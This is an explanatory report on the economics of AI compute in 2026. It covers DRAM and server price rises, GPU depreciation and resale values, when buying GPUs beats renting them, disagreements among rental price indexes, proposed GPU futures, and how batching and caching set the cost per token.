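The rise began with memory, because demand from AI data centres exceeded supply. Servers use large amounts of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and data-centre GPUs carry a faster, stacked kind called high-bandwidth memory. Both were in short supply. *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), from the market research company TrendForce, forecast that DRAM contract prices would rise by 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, and prices for server solid-state drives by 53 to 58%. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that two common types of DRAM were on course to cost about four and five times as much as a year earlier.

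Server makers then raised their prices by considerably more than their component costs had risen. According to SemiAnalysis, they did this to protect their margins while costs were climbing quickly. A maker that quotes a price today and buys the memory months later can lose money on the order, so it charges extra to cover that risk. Some cloud companies delayed or abandoned projects because of the higher prices, which kept new GPUs off the rental market and made existing ones more valuable.

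By November, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro were asking some customers for 25%, 30% or even 45% more than they had agreed in orders signed months before, according to ICTjournal's *Serveurs IA* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. One source estimated that prices for servers with NVIDIA GPUs had risen by at least 20 to 30%. Memory costs accounted for much of the increase, though the article does not separate the makers' margins from their costs.

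The trading firm XTX Markets took Dell to court in Ireland over one such demand. XTX had negotiated a price of $549 million, and says it paid another $5 million to keep that price stable. Dell then asked for a further $62 million to $70 million. *Dell sued by Finnish company over $70m price increase* (The Irish Times, 2026), which appears to cover the same case, reported that Dell was unwilling to lose tens of millions of dollars on the deal. The case was still open in November. Until a court rules, buyers with a "fixed" price have reason to budget for an increase before delivery.

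Memory prices were still rising at the end of 2026, but more slowly. On December 1, 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reported TrendForce's forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter, or 15 to 20% with high-bandwidth memory included. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecasts of the increases for ordinary DRAM in 2027: 5 to 10% in the first quarter, 3 to 8% in the second and 0 to 5% in each of the last two. Compounded, these increases would make DRAM 8 to 31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

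Server prices will probably rise too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* that NVIDIA's largest customers have learned their AI servers will cost over 15% more from early 2027. If these forecasts hold, a buyer gains nothing by waiting for cheaper memory, though a newer GPU might still do more work for the money.

### The dispute over useful life

Depreciation spreads the cost of a server over its expected life in a company's accounts. The simplest method, straight-line depreciation, charges the same amount each year. A $650,000 server with no resale value costs about $217,000 a year over three years, or about $108,000 a year over six. Choosing six years makes a cloud company's profits look better without changing what it paid.

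In 2025 critics argued that new designs arrive so quickly that GPUs lose their value within two to four years, while some cloud companies depreciated them over six. They reasoned that if a new GPU does the same work for a third of the cost, nobody will pay the old rate for an older one, even if it still runs perfectly. Many observers therefore expected H100 rents to fall sharply once the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200, arrived in volume.

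SemiAnalysis found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, which shows that chips of that age were still economically useful. By November, H100 rents had risen by nearly 60% in a year, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026).

NVIDIA typically guarantees neoclouds a minimum hourly price for six years, in deals much like the one it made with CoreWeave. In an illustration by Nishball and colleagues, the guaranteed price for a GB300, a newer Blackwell GPU, starts at $3.68 an hour and averages $2.36 over the six years. The guarantee also supports assuming a longer life, since it is evidence that NVIDIA expects old GPUs to keep some value. But NVIDIA profits from selling new ones, and a neocloud that had to rely on the guarantee would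 roughly break even or lose a little.

Resale prices are harder to interpret. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), a reseller's article, supports the critics. It reports that large companies were retiring GPU clusters barely two years old, and that A100s, the generation before the H100, had fallen from $10,000–15,000 new in 2023 to $2,800–4,500 used. Even so, the A100s kept about 30% of their price after three years, so a resale value of 20% after four years is a cautious assumption for the reference machine.

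Other figures are much higher. Silicon Data, as reported by 金融界, found that used B200s were selling for 158% of their launch price, and that older A100s and H100s were worth far more than three- or five-year straight-line depreciation would predict. However, the article describes a rise in B200 rents from just under $5 to at most $5.80 as 50 to 80%, when it is less than 20%, so its arithmetic should be treated with caution.

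IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) gives a range of $6,000 to $22,000 for used H100s. Stoa's marketplace page, *The market behind AI hardware*, showed $25,860 in August, but its prices were marked as illustrative. These figures are too far apart to justify a purchase that depends on a high resale value. If the reference server kept half its price, owning it would cost $4.91 per GPU-hour.

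The evidence from 2026 favours a useful life of more than three years, but six years is less certain. Most H100s are not yet old enough to test that figure, and their high rents come from a shortage. One proposed explanation for the high rents is tight credit. If cloud companies cannot borrow to buy new GPUs, the old ones stay in demand. Rents could then fall when borrowing becomes easier, even if AI use does not decline.

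The critics' case would strengthen again if one-year H100 rents dropped as large GB300 clusters opened, if customers started renewing only at much lower rates, or if actual sale prices, not just asking prices, fell below the straight-line value. SemiAnalysis is also watching whether the chip and memory shortage eases and whether AI companies' revenue keeps growing. The strongest evidence would be operators switching off working H100s because the rent no longer covered their running costs.

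Running the reference machine costs about $2.82 per GPU-hour excluding the purchase price, or $1.71 without the support contract. If equivalent GPUs rent for less than the owner's running cost, the owner saves money by switching the server off and renting instead. A cloud company with lower running costs can profitably keep the same machine for longer, so the six-year life it assumes may not suit a smaller buyer.

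### What a cloud company pays for the same machine

Cloud companies publish few of their purchasing terms, so the comparison below uses known interest rates and assumes the other terms. Each saving is the effect of changing only that input for the reference machine.

| Input | Single buyer | Large cloud company | Saving per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server price | $650,000 | $552,500 (assumed 15% discount) | $0.55 |
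| Cost of capital | 10% | 5.9% | $0.29 |
| Electricity, with overhead | 18 cents per kWh | 7.7 cents per kWh (assumed) | $0.14 |
| Staff | A quarter of an engineer | A hundredth of an engineer (assumed) | $0.68 |

Together these changes reduce the cost from $5.51 to about $3.89. A cloud company that also repaired its own machines for 5% of their price a year would pay about $3.34.

**Purchase discount.** Supermicro advertises 5% off for five or more servers. The largest customers can also negotiate directly for memory. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) reports that several American cloud companies have multi-year contracts that cap what suppliers can charge them. By December such caps covered nearly half of all DRAM purchases. Rising prices still affect large buyers, though. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take up 47% of the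 big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

**Interest rate.** Meta pays about 5.0% on five-year bonds. CoreWeave got a loan at 5.9% because Meta backed it, compared with about 10% on its own credit, and smaller firms pay even more. Nishball and colleagues calculate that raising a neocloud's borrowing cost from 5.62% to 10% cuts its pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. Lenders usually finance only 70 to 80% of the hardware's value, and the investors who supply the rest expect a higher return, so the table's 5.9% somewhat understates the cloud company's financing cost.

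The cloud company's figure is based on electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and an overhead ratio of 1.1, which Lenovo says liquid cooling can achieve. Cheap power matters a great deal to a company with 100,000 GPUs, but it saves an owner of eight GPUs less than $10,000 a year.

**Staff per machine.** Even a single server needs someone to update its software, watch for faults and deal with the manufacturer, but four servers may take hardly more of that person's time. If the same quarter of an engineer's time covered four servers, the cost would fall to $4.97 per GPU-hour, a bigger saving than the reference buyer would get from borrowing at CoreWeave's Meta-backed rate. A hospital or university that already has a machine room and staff to run it can therefore own GPUs more cheaply than a start-up buying its first server.

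## What does renting a GPU cost, and when is buying cheaper?

In late November 2026 a B200 rented for $7.21 an hour on the price index of the data company Silicon Data, compared with about $5.51 for the owned reference server. At those prices, buying is cheaper for an organisation that needs its GPUs more than about 76% of the time, or 18 hours a day. A year earlier the index price was $4.59, and renting was the better choice for almost everyone.

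### Who rents, and for how long

The most flexible rentals are interruptible, or "spot", which means the provider can take the GPU back at short notice. They suit work that can stop and resume, such as processing a backlog of documents overnight. They normally cost less than other rentals, but shortages can remove the discount. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 customers were competing to pay $14 per GPU-hour for interruptible B200s at AWS.

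On-demand rental is also charged by the hour, but the customer decides when it ends. RunPod and Lambda specialise in it, while many other providers offer only the GPUs left over from their contract customers. Posted prices vary widely. In July 2026, IntuitionLabs found H100s for as little as $1.38 an hour on marketplaces, about a ninth of the highest hyperscaler price.

Smaller AI labs and companies with AI products mostly rent GPUs on one- to three-year contracts at privately negotiated prices, and typically pay a quarter of the contract in advance. By mid-2026, only a few neoclouds still offered one-year terms, and some wanted up to 100% in advance, according to SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan*. In late 2026, a two-year contract for eight B200s cost about $5.99 per GPU-hour, or $840,000 in total. Paying all of that in advance would take more cash than buying the server for $650,000.

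The largest AI labs sign four- or five-year contracts for whole clusters, often of 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s. They help design the network and storage, and run their own software on the bare machines. Neoclouds like these deals because banks will lend against them. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract and resells the capacity to a lab, so the neocloud can borrow on the hyperscaler's credit.

These large deals also affect people who rent eight GPUs. For most of 2026, five-year contracts absorbed nearly all new capacity and the market for terms under three years almost stopped, according to SemiAnalysis, as cited in 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026).

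### Why posted prices lag behind negotiated ones

Providers rarely change on-demand prices. They cut them when too many GPUs sit unrented and raise them when they are confident they can rent them out at a higher rate. Otherwise, only the number of free GPUs changes. Contract prices respond sooner because each deal is negotiated afresh.

The history on SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page shows posted on-demand prices lagging behind contract prices. One-year H100 contract prices rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, but the typical range for on-demand H100s stayed at $2.20 to $3.00 until January, and the page lists them as sold out from February. A buyer who watched only posted prices would have had no warning before the GPUs ran out.

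Hyperscalers can be even slower to change their prices. In early 2026, AWS raised the price of a server with eight H200s, an improved version of the H100, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour. *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market* (2026), an article from a company that lends against GPUs, calls this the first major cloud price change in 18 months.

Negotiated prices are usually lower as well. In April 2026, B200s averaged $3.82 in private deals, compared with a listed $5.24, and B300s averaged $4.03, compared with $5.20, according to Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?*. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two H100 figures come from different samples, so the gap is only a rough guide to the discount a buyer might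 get.

A longer commitment does not always bring a lower price. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies have paid more than the current on-demand rate to be sure of having GPUs later.

### How rents fell and then rose

Rents fell for two years before they rose. SemiAnalysis' composite index for the H100 averaged $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.84 in October 2025. One-year contracts fell from around $3.00 to $1.70 over the same period. The B200 seemed to be following the same path. TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*, citing the Financial Times, described a drop from about $3.20 in early 2025 to $2.80. By November 2025 so many B200s had reached the market that renting one cost only 28 cents an hour more than renting an H200, according to the investor Tunguz. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, recalls in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data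 & Compute Exchange* that people questioned the need for a price index because they expected rents to keep falling forever.

Then demand overtook supply. SemiAnalysis attributes this to coding agents, image and video generation, and the spread of open-weight models, at a time when expensive memory was delaying new servers. By April the B200 cost $1.80 more than the H200. Ornn, which also publishes GPU prices, recorded a B200 peak of $6.11 on May 30. According to Akash Network, which sells computing capacity, the median on-demand rate in August was $6.22.

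Prices rose most for short rentals. Between May and November, Silicon Data's interruptible B200 price rose by 28%, its 12-month contract price by 22% and its 24-month price by 14%, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. This pattern would make sense if buyers and sellers expected part of the shortage to pass within two years.

### Why B200 indexes disagree

In early December 2026, four indexes of the B200's rental price ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 an hour. Silicon Data, Ornn, SemiAnalysis and Platts (S&P Global's price-reporting business) publish the indexes. GPU rentals have no central exchange, so each publisher decides which prices to collect and how to combine them.

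A rental price index depends heavily on which sellers it includes and how it weights them. If neoclouds charge $6 and hyperscalers $12, an index that gives hyperscalers a fifth of the weight comes to $7.20, and one that gives them half comes to $9.00. SemiAnalysis weights hyperscalers more heavily than neoclouds and marketplaces, which tends to raise its figure. Its H100 index also includes surveys of negotiated contracts, but its B200 index relies on prices collected from sellers and marketplaces. Ornn tracks the prices of completed deals, which are often lower than advertised prices.

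Publishers also differ in how they handle missing prices and outliers. If a seller's price is missing for an hour, SemiAnalysis reuses the last one for a limited time, and it rejects implausible jumps. Such rules keep one faulty entry from moving the index, but they can delay when a real price change shows up in it.

A reader can therefore compare one index with itself over time, but not with another index. Silicon Data's index rose by 57% in the year to late November. Comparing its $7.21 with TrendForce's $2.80 from 2025 would wrongly suggest that rents had risen by 158%. For a purchase, a written quote for the right number of GPUs, contract length and network is better evidence than any index.

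### The utilisation at which owning wins

An owner pays for every hour of the year, an on-demand renter only for the hours rented. If c is the owner's cost per available GPU-hour, p the rental price and u the share of hours for which the organisation needs the GPUs, the yearly costs per GPU are

owner: c × 8,760

renter: p × u × 8,760

Owning is cheaper when u is greater than c ÷ p. The table gives this threshold for the reference server at its late-2026 price of $650,000 ($5.51 per GPU-hour) and its January 2026 price of $417,000 ($4.21 per GPU-hour).

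| Rental price per GPU-hour | Threshold for a $650,000 server | Threshold for a $417,000 server |
|---|---|---|
| $4.59 (Silicon Data, November 2025) | 120% | 92% |
| $5.99 (two-year rate, late 2026) | 92% | 70% |
| $7.21 (Silicon Data, November 2026) | 76% | 58% |

A threshold above 100% means that renting is cheaper even for a machine in constant use. The choice among the four December indexes alone can move the threshold for the $650,000 server from 62% to 83%, so an organisation that expects to need its GPUs about 70% of the time can't tell from published prices whether renting or buying is cheaper.

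Utilisation here means the share of hours for which the organisation would otherwise have to rent. A hospital chatbot that must answer at any hour therefore has a utilisation of 100%, however few people use it. At a rental price of $7.21 per GPU-hour, owning the server would save the hospital about $9,900 a month. A design office that runs a model eight hours a day, 21 days a month, needs the GPUs only 23% of the time. Eight B200s would cost it about $9,700 a month to rent and $32,200 to own.

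Whether to buy also depends on the size of the server. An organisation that needs two GPUs around the clock would use at most a quarter of an eight-GPU server, so it should rent. One that needs eight GPUs at all times and another eight in office hours could buy one server and rent the other eight GPUs, but only if on-demand GPUs are available when the office opens, which they were not in February 2026.

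Renters also have some staff costs, because somebody still has to install and update the model. If half of the engineer's time in the ownership bill went on work a renter would also have to do, the fair comparison would use $5.15 instead of $5.51, and the threshold at $7.21 would fall to 71%.

Akash Network, which earns money when teams rent GPUs, says renting remains cheaper for most teams. That may well be true, since many teams use GPUs for only part of the day.

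### A reservation carries the same idle-time risk

At the two-year rate in the table, the renter pays for every hour, whether or not the GPU is in use. A GPU reserved at $5.99 an hour that stands idle half the time costs $11.98 per useful hour, compared with $11.02 for an owned one. Low utilisation raises both figures in the same proportion, so it gives no reason to prefer the reservation. Owning saves 48 cents per GPU for every hour, used or idle, or about $33,600 a year for the server. The 92% threshold would apply only if the renter could get the $5.99 rate without a commitment.

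The reservation does limit how long the renter bears the risk. The $5.51 assumes that the owner keeps the server for four years, while the renter can leave after two. An owner who sold after two years would need to get about $364,000 for the server, or 56% of its price, to do as well as the renter. That looks easy in a shortage, but few buyers will pay that much if rents have collapsed by then.

A renter with too much reserved capacity can sometimes sublet it. SemiAnalysis heard of renters dividing up their clusters to sublet them in early 2026, when GPUs were scarce and subletting was presumably profitable. By early December, brokers thought some start-ups were subletting because they had committed to more servers than they needed, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported. These start-ups have to sublet at the current market rate, regardless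 of the rate they agreed to pay.

### Unsold servers and lower rents in November 2026

Several reports in late November suggested that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, citing a SemiAnalysis note to clients, reported that SpaceX, which rents out GPUs from its data centres, had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. After Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, SpaceX offered them to new tenants at around $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate.

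By then, Ornn's index for the B300 had fallen 24% from its October peak, and its index for the B200 had fallen about 9% from its early November peak, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly drop on record for most of those contracts.

SemiAnalysis points to new supply for 2027 and does not think demand has weakened. It lists three sources: more than 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity from an NVIDIA programme, mostly for contracts of one to three years; up to 3 gigawatts from SpaceX; and about 300 megawatts that a new US export rule has taken away from overseas customers. With more to choose from, buyers could negotiate again and book 20,000 GB300s for February 2027.

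Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says there are now two markets, with rents still rising fast for large clusters with fast networks and falling for those with fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and slower connections. SpaceX rents out large clusters, so he has a financial interest in how the market is seen. But he also said that SpaceX urgently wanted to rent GB300s that were already running, which fits his description.

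In the week to November 28, one measure of the B200's rental price rose by 4.7% to $9.52, while the B300's fell by 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). On Ornn's index, the B200's price had fallen but was still 48% higher than in late August.

The evidence supports SemiAnalysis' explanation better than a collapse in demand, but SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals and so has an interest in an active market. The cause matters less to someone deciding whether to buy than to NVIDIA's shareholders, because new supply lowers rents just as weaker demand does. JPMorgan estimated in June that makers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026. Musk's small, slower clusters are also the kind most readers would rent. A buyer who can wait a few months has some reason to do so, though server prices may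 rise in the meantime.

### How a forecast would have misled a buyer

A forward curve gives an expected price for each future date. Silicon Data's curve represents the industry's "collective expectation" of on-demand rents, according to SiliconANGLE. In November 2025, it implied that a B200 would rent for $3.91 a year later. The actual rent was $7.21, 84% higher.

An organisation that needed eight B200s around the clock and consulted the curve at the time would reasonably have decided to rent. Owning would have cost roughly $4.21 per GPU-hour, less than the rent at the time of $4.59 but more than the forecast rent. By late November 2026, the organisation would have been paying $3.00 more per GPU-hour than an owner, a rate of $210,000 a year for the eight GPUs. Buying the server would by then have cost over $200,000 more than it would have originally.

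Prediction-market traders also misjudged rents. In June 2026, after the B200's rental price had fallen from its May peak on Ornn's index, traders on Kalshi doubted that it would pass $6.11 again, according to TechNews 科技新報's *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). By early December, all four indexes, including Ornn's, were above $6.60.

Both forecasts were too low, but the next could just as easily be too high. If rents fell to $3.91 soon after an organisation bought the reference server, owning would cost it $1.60 per GPU-hour more than renting, or about $112,000 a year. It would probably keep using the machine, because running it costs only $2.82 an hour once the purchase is paid for. Selling the server would do little to limit the loss, since used GPUs lose value when rents fall.

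A slower decline in rents can also reverse the answer. If rents start at $7.21 and fall by a constant percentage each year, an owner who uses the reference server all the time for four years, at a 10% cost of capital, breaks even when the decline is about 19% a year. If the server is worthless at the end, the break-even decline is only about 14% a year. One-year H100 contract prices fell by roughly 24% a year between late 2023 and October 2025. If rents returned to that trend, buying in December 2026 would cost more than renting, even for a server in constant use.

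Such a buyer is therefore betting that rents will stay high for several years. An organisation that needs GPUs steadily but does not want to make that bet can reserve them for a year or two, if it can find a contract that does not require a large advance payment.

### Proposed futures on GPU rents

Futures would let owners and renters fix a price in advance. CME Group, which runs the largest American futures exchanges, planned to launch contracts on H100 and B200 rental prices on October 5, 2026, with Silicon Data supplying the prices. A renter worried about rising costs could buy futures, and an owner worried about a glut could sell them. If an owner sells at $7 and the index falls to $4, the $3 gain makes up for having bought a machine when renting would have been cheaper.

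The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of these markets, has delayed the launch twice. In September it extended its review by 45 days, to November 9, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). It then added at least 60 more days, which makes trading unlikely before 2027, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), citing the Financial Times. The regulator worries that most rents come from private contracts and that a few large suppliers or customers could manipulate an index built on them. CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, questioned why the review was taking so long when Kalshi already offers a similar product (Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). The CFTC's request for comments on such contracts drew more than 100 responses, according to Srinivasan (2026), in *CFTC weighs approach to compute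 derivatives as AI economy expands*.

The regulator's concern is reasonable because four indexes for the same chip differ by as much as $2.30 an hour. That gap would also make futures less useful to renters. If a provider raises its price by $2 but the index behind the future rises by only 50 cents, the future would offset little of the increase. Small organisations may benefit mainly through their lenders, who could use futures to guard against a fall in the value of GPUs held as collateral and might then charge less interest.

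## Why does the cost of a token depend on how busy the machine is?

An owned or reserved server costs the same for an hour in which it writes millions of tokens as for an hour in which it writes none. The cost of a token therefore depends on how many tokens share the hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ millions of tokens per hour at full load ÷ utilisation

Suppose a server costs $20 an hour and can write 10,000 tokens a second. At full load it writes 36 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $0.56. At 10% utilisation it writes 3.6 million for the same $20, so a million tokens cost $5.56.

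Utilisation in this formula is the number of tokens the server produces divided by the number it could produce. It can be far lower than the share of hours for which an organisation needs the server, which is the figure that determines whether to rent or buy. The hospital chatbot, for example, needs its GPUs all the time but may use very little of their capacity. Similarly, if an office's 500 employees each generate 20,000 output tokens on a working day, the server in the example could produce them all in under 17 minutes.

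### How batching spreads the cost

When one person is using a model, the cost of each new token includes the full cost of reading the parameters from memory. When a hundred people are using it, the software batches the next step of all hundred conversations. The accelerator then reads each part of the model once, applies it to every conversation and produces a hundred tokens.

Each conversation still needs its own arithmetic and its own key-value cache, which the accelerator also reads at every step. As the batch grows, this per-conversation work takes up a larger share of each step's time, and the caches fill the memory.

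The next table shows this calculation for Llama 3 70B, at two bytes per parameter, on a DGX B200 server with 64 TB a second of memory bandwidth. Each conversation is about 4,000 tokens long and has a 1.3 GB cache. The server costs $44 an hour, as the reference server does. The speeds are upper limits, so real costs are higher.

| Conversations at once | Read at each step | Tokens a second per user | Tokens a second in total | Cost per million output tokens |
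|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 GB | 450 | 450 | $27 |
| 10 | 153 GB | 420 | 4,200 | $2.93 |
| 100 | 270 GB | 240 | 24,000 | $0.52 |
| 900 | 1,310 GB | 49 | 44,000 | $0.28 |

Going from one user to ten cuts the cost per token by a factor of nine and barely slows anyone down. Going from 100 users to 900 cuts it by less than half, because by then the caches make up almost 90% of what the accelerator reads. The memory fills up at about 1,000 conversations. If the conversations were much shorter, the server could hold more of them, and arithmetic speed would become the limit instead.

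Models that need less cache per token can serve bigger batches. DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the largest Llama 3 model, according to *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (Mazurek and Schreiber, 2025).

Real servers fall furthest short of these limits when they have few users. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs*, calculate that eight B200s could write 3,047 tokens a second for a single user of the Chinese model GLM-5 if memory speed were the only limit. The best result they list for ordinary serving software is 256 tokens a second. A GPU runs a model as thousands of small programs, one after another, and starting and stopping each one takes time. This delay hardly matters in a big batch, but it takes up most of the time when there is only one user.

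### Speed for one user against output for all

Operators can choose how large to make their batches. InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' open benchmark of AI hardware and software, measures how that choice affects speed and output. Shan and colleagues report that in one configuration, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Answers arrived about ten times faster, but each token cost about thirty times as much.

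In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) put the cost of a million output tokens from DeepSeek-R1 on B200s at about $0.56 when each user gets 50 tokens a second and about $4 at 125. They think this tradeoff between speed and cost explains the "fast mode" that Anthropic launched in early 2026, which was about 2.5 times as fast as the normal service for 6 to 12 times the price. If so, Anthropic would have needed only smaller batches, not special chips.

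"Full load" in the cost formula therefore depends on how long users are willing to wait. Fifty tokens a second is much faster than people read, so it suits a chatbot, but a programmer waiting for an agent may want more. A buyer who takes a throughput figure from a benchmark or a vendor should ask how fast each user's answer arrived in that test, because the highest figures usually come from very large batches, in which every user waits longer.

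Better software can ease this trade-off. In multi-token prediction, extra parts of some models predict several tokens ahead. The full model then checks all the predictions in one pass, so one read of the parameters can yield several tokens. Patel and colleagues found that this lowered the cost of a million tokens from about $2.35 to $0.11 on GB300s running DeepSeek-R1 at 150 tokens a second per user. The gain is smaller in large batches, where the GPU has less spare arithmetic capacity for checking predictions, so owners with few users benefit most.

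### Why input tokens cost less, and repeated ones less still

Prefill handles the whole prompt in one pass, so a 2,000-token prompt works like a batch of 2,000, even if only one person is using the machine.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek's model on twelve servers, each with eight H100s. Some servers read prompts while the others wrote answers. A server could read 52,300 tokens a second or write 22,300, so an output token took 2.3 times as much machine time as an input token. Providers typically charge four or five times as much for output. On a quiet server, the gap in machine time is wider than either figure, because a long prompt still uses the GPU's full capacity but writing a single answer doesn't.

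Repeated input is cheaper still. If a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server can reuse the stored key-value cache and process only what follows. This technique, called prompt caching, matters most for agents, which send their whole history to the model at every step. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a benchmark built from recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. In an illustrative session of 20 requests, 92.6% of the input comes from the cache. According to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), such agents dominated inference traffic by August 2026 and had a cache hit rate above 95%.

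In 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million uncached input tokens for R1, $0.14 per million cached input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. At those prices, the median agent request would cost 7.9 cents without caching and 2.5 cents with 92.6% of its input cached. Output accounts for a tenth of a cent in both cases.

Owners can use prompt caching too, though it saves them machine time rather than lowering a bill. They have to store the caches between requests, and at DeepSeek V3's 70 kilobytes per token, a 142,000-token history takes up about 10 GB, so operators move idle caches to ordinary memory or disk. A cache can be reused only where the new prompt matches the old one from the first token onward. Putting the current time at the start of a prompt therefore prevents reuse, which can be avoided by starting with fixed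 instructions and putting the time at the end.

### What large providers gain from scale

Mixture-of-experts models need many more users than ordinary models to benefit from batching, because different tokens use different experts. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, choosing 8 of 256 experts in most layers. Patel and colleagues found that a batch of 32 requests uses 50 to 60% of the experts in a layer. The accelerators then read roughly 370 billion parameters to produce 32 tokens, or about 12 billion per token, which is a third of what a single user needs. In an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters, the same batch would cut the reading per token to 1/32 of what a single user needs.

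Large providers deal with this by spreading the experts over many GPUs. On one eight-GPU server, each GPU holds 32 of DeepSeek's experts for every layer. On 64 GPUs, each holds four, which leaves more memory for conversations, and each expert serves tokens from eight times as many users. The GPUs need fast connections because tokens travel between them at every layer. The operator also has to spread the work evenly, because one overloaded GPU slows the entire system while the others sit idle, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*.

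Linking more GPUs together has a large benefit at moderate speeds. At 60 tokens a second per user, each GPU in NVIDIA's 72-GPU GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as each B200 in an eight-GPU server. At 130 tokens a second, the advantage had nearly disappeared and the rack cost more per token. A small owner is therefore at less of a disadvantage when serving users quickly than when producing tokens cheaply in high volume.

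Providers with customers around the world can also keep their machines busy for more of the day, since evening in one region is morning in another. *SkyWalker* (2025) tested a system that sends requests to whichever region has spare capacity. The system cut serving costs by 25% compared with other systems.

DeepSeek's account of its own service, published on GitHub in March 2025, shows how heavy traffic affects the cost of a token. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek's models processed 608 billion input tokens in 24 hours, 56.3% of them from cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek said it used 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average, each with eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China.

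DeepSeek's published figures are consistent with each other. At its assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, an average of 226.75 servers with 8 GPUs each costs $87,072 a day, exactly the daily cost it stated. It reported throughput of about 73,700 input tokens a second for a server reading prompts and 14,800 output tokens a second for one writing answers. At those rates, the day's traffic needs about 96 servers for reading and 131 for writing, and the total of 227 is in line with the stated average. Reading then costs about $0.06 per million input tokens, counting cached ones, and writing costs about $0.30 per million output tokens.

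The profit figure needs more caution. At R1's prices, the traffic would have brought in $562,027 a day, which DeepSeek described as a margin of 545%. That is profit as a share of cost; as a share of revenue, the usual meaning of margin, it is about 85%. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was substantially lower, according to The News' *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*. Its V3 model was cheaper than R1, its website and app were free, and it gave discounts at night. The cost figure covers only GPU rent, not staff, research or training.

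The average of 226.75 servers also leaves out idle time. When traffic fell at night, DeepSeek moved servers to research and training and stopped counting them as a cost of inference. Keeping all 278 servers on inference around the clock would have cost $106,752 a day, or 23% more. An office with a single server usually has no research team to use it at night, so its inference cost includes the idle hours.

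Other companies can copy the technology. LMSYS nearly matched DeepSeek's throughput with open-source software, at a cost of $0.20 per million output tokens. That figure assumes $2 per GPU-hour and servers running at full load, and it covers only the servers that generate answers, not those that process prompts. An owner can install the same software but will rarely have enough requests to keep twelve servers fully loaded.

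### How busy GPUs are in practice

The lowest widely reported figure comes from Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud bills. Using data up to April 2026, it found that GPU utilisation averaged 5% in its customers' rented clusters on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters* (Knowles, 2026) gives the full sample as 23,000 clusters. (Kubernetes is software that assigns applications to machines.) These are direct measurements, so they are better evidence than a survey. But Cast AI profits from finding waste, and it measured organisations before they turned on its automation, so the sample may lean towards those with a problem to fix. It also seems to use "utilisation" in more than one sense, since the figure in one of its examples rises from about 100% to between 200 and 300%. The best cluster it describes, with 136 H200 GPUs,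 sustained 49%.

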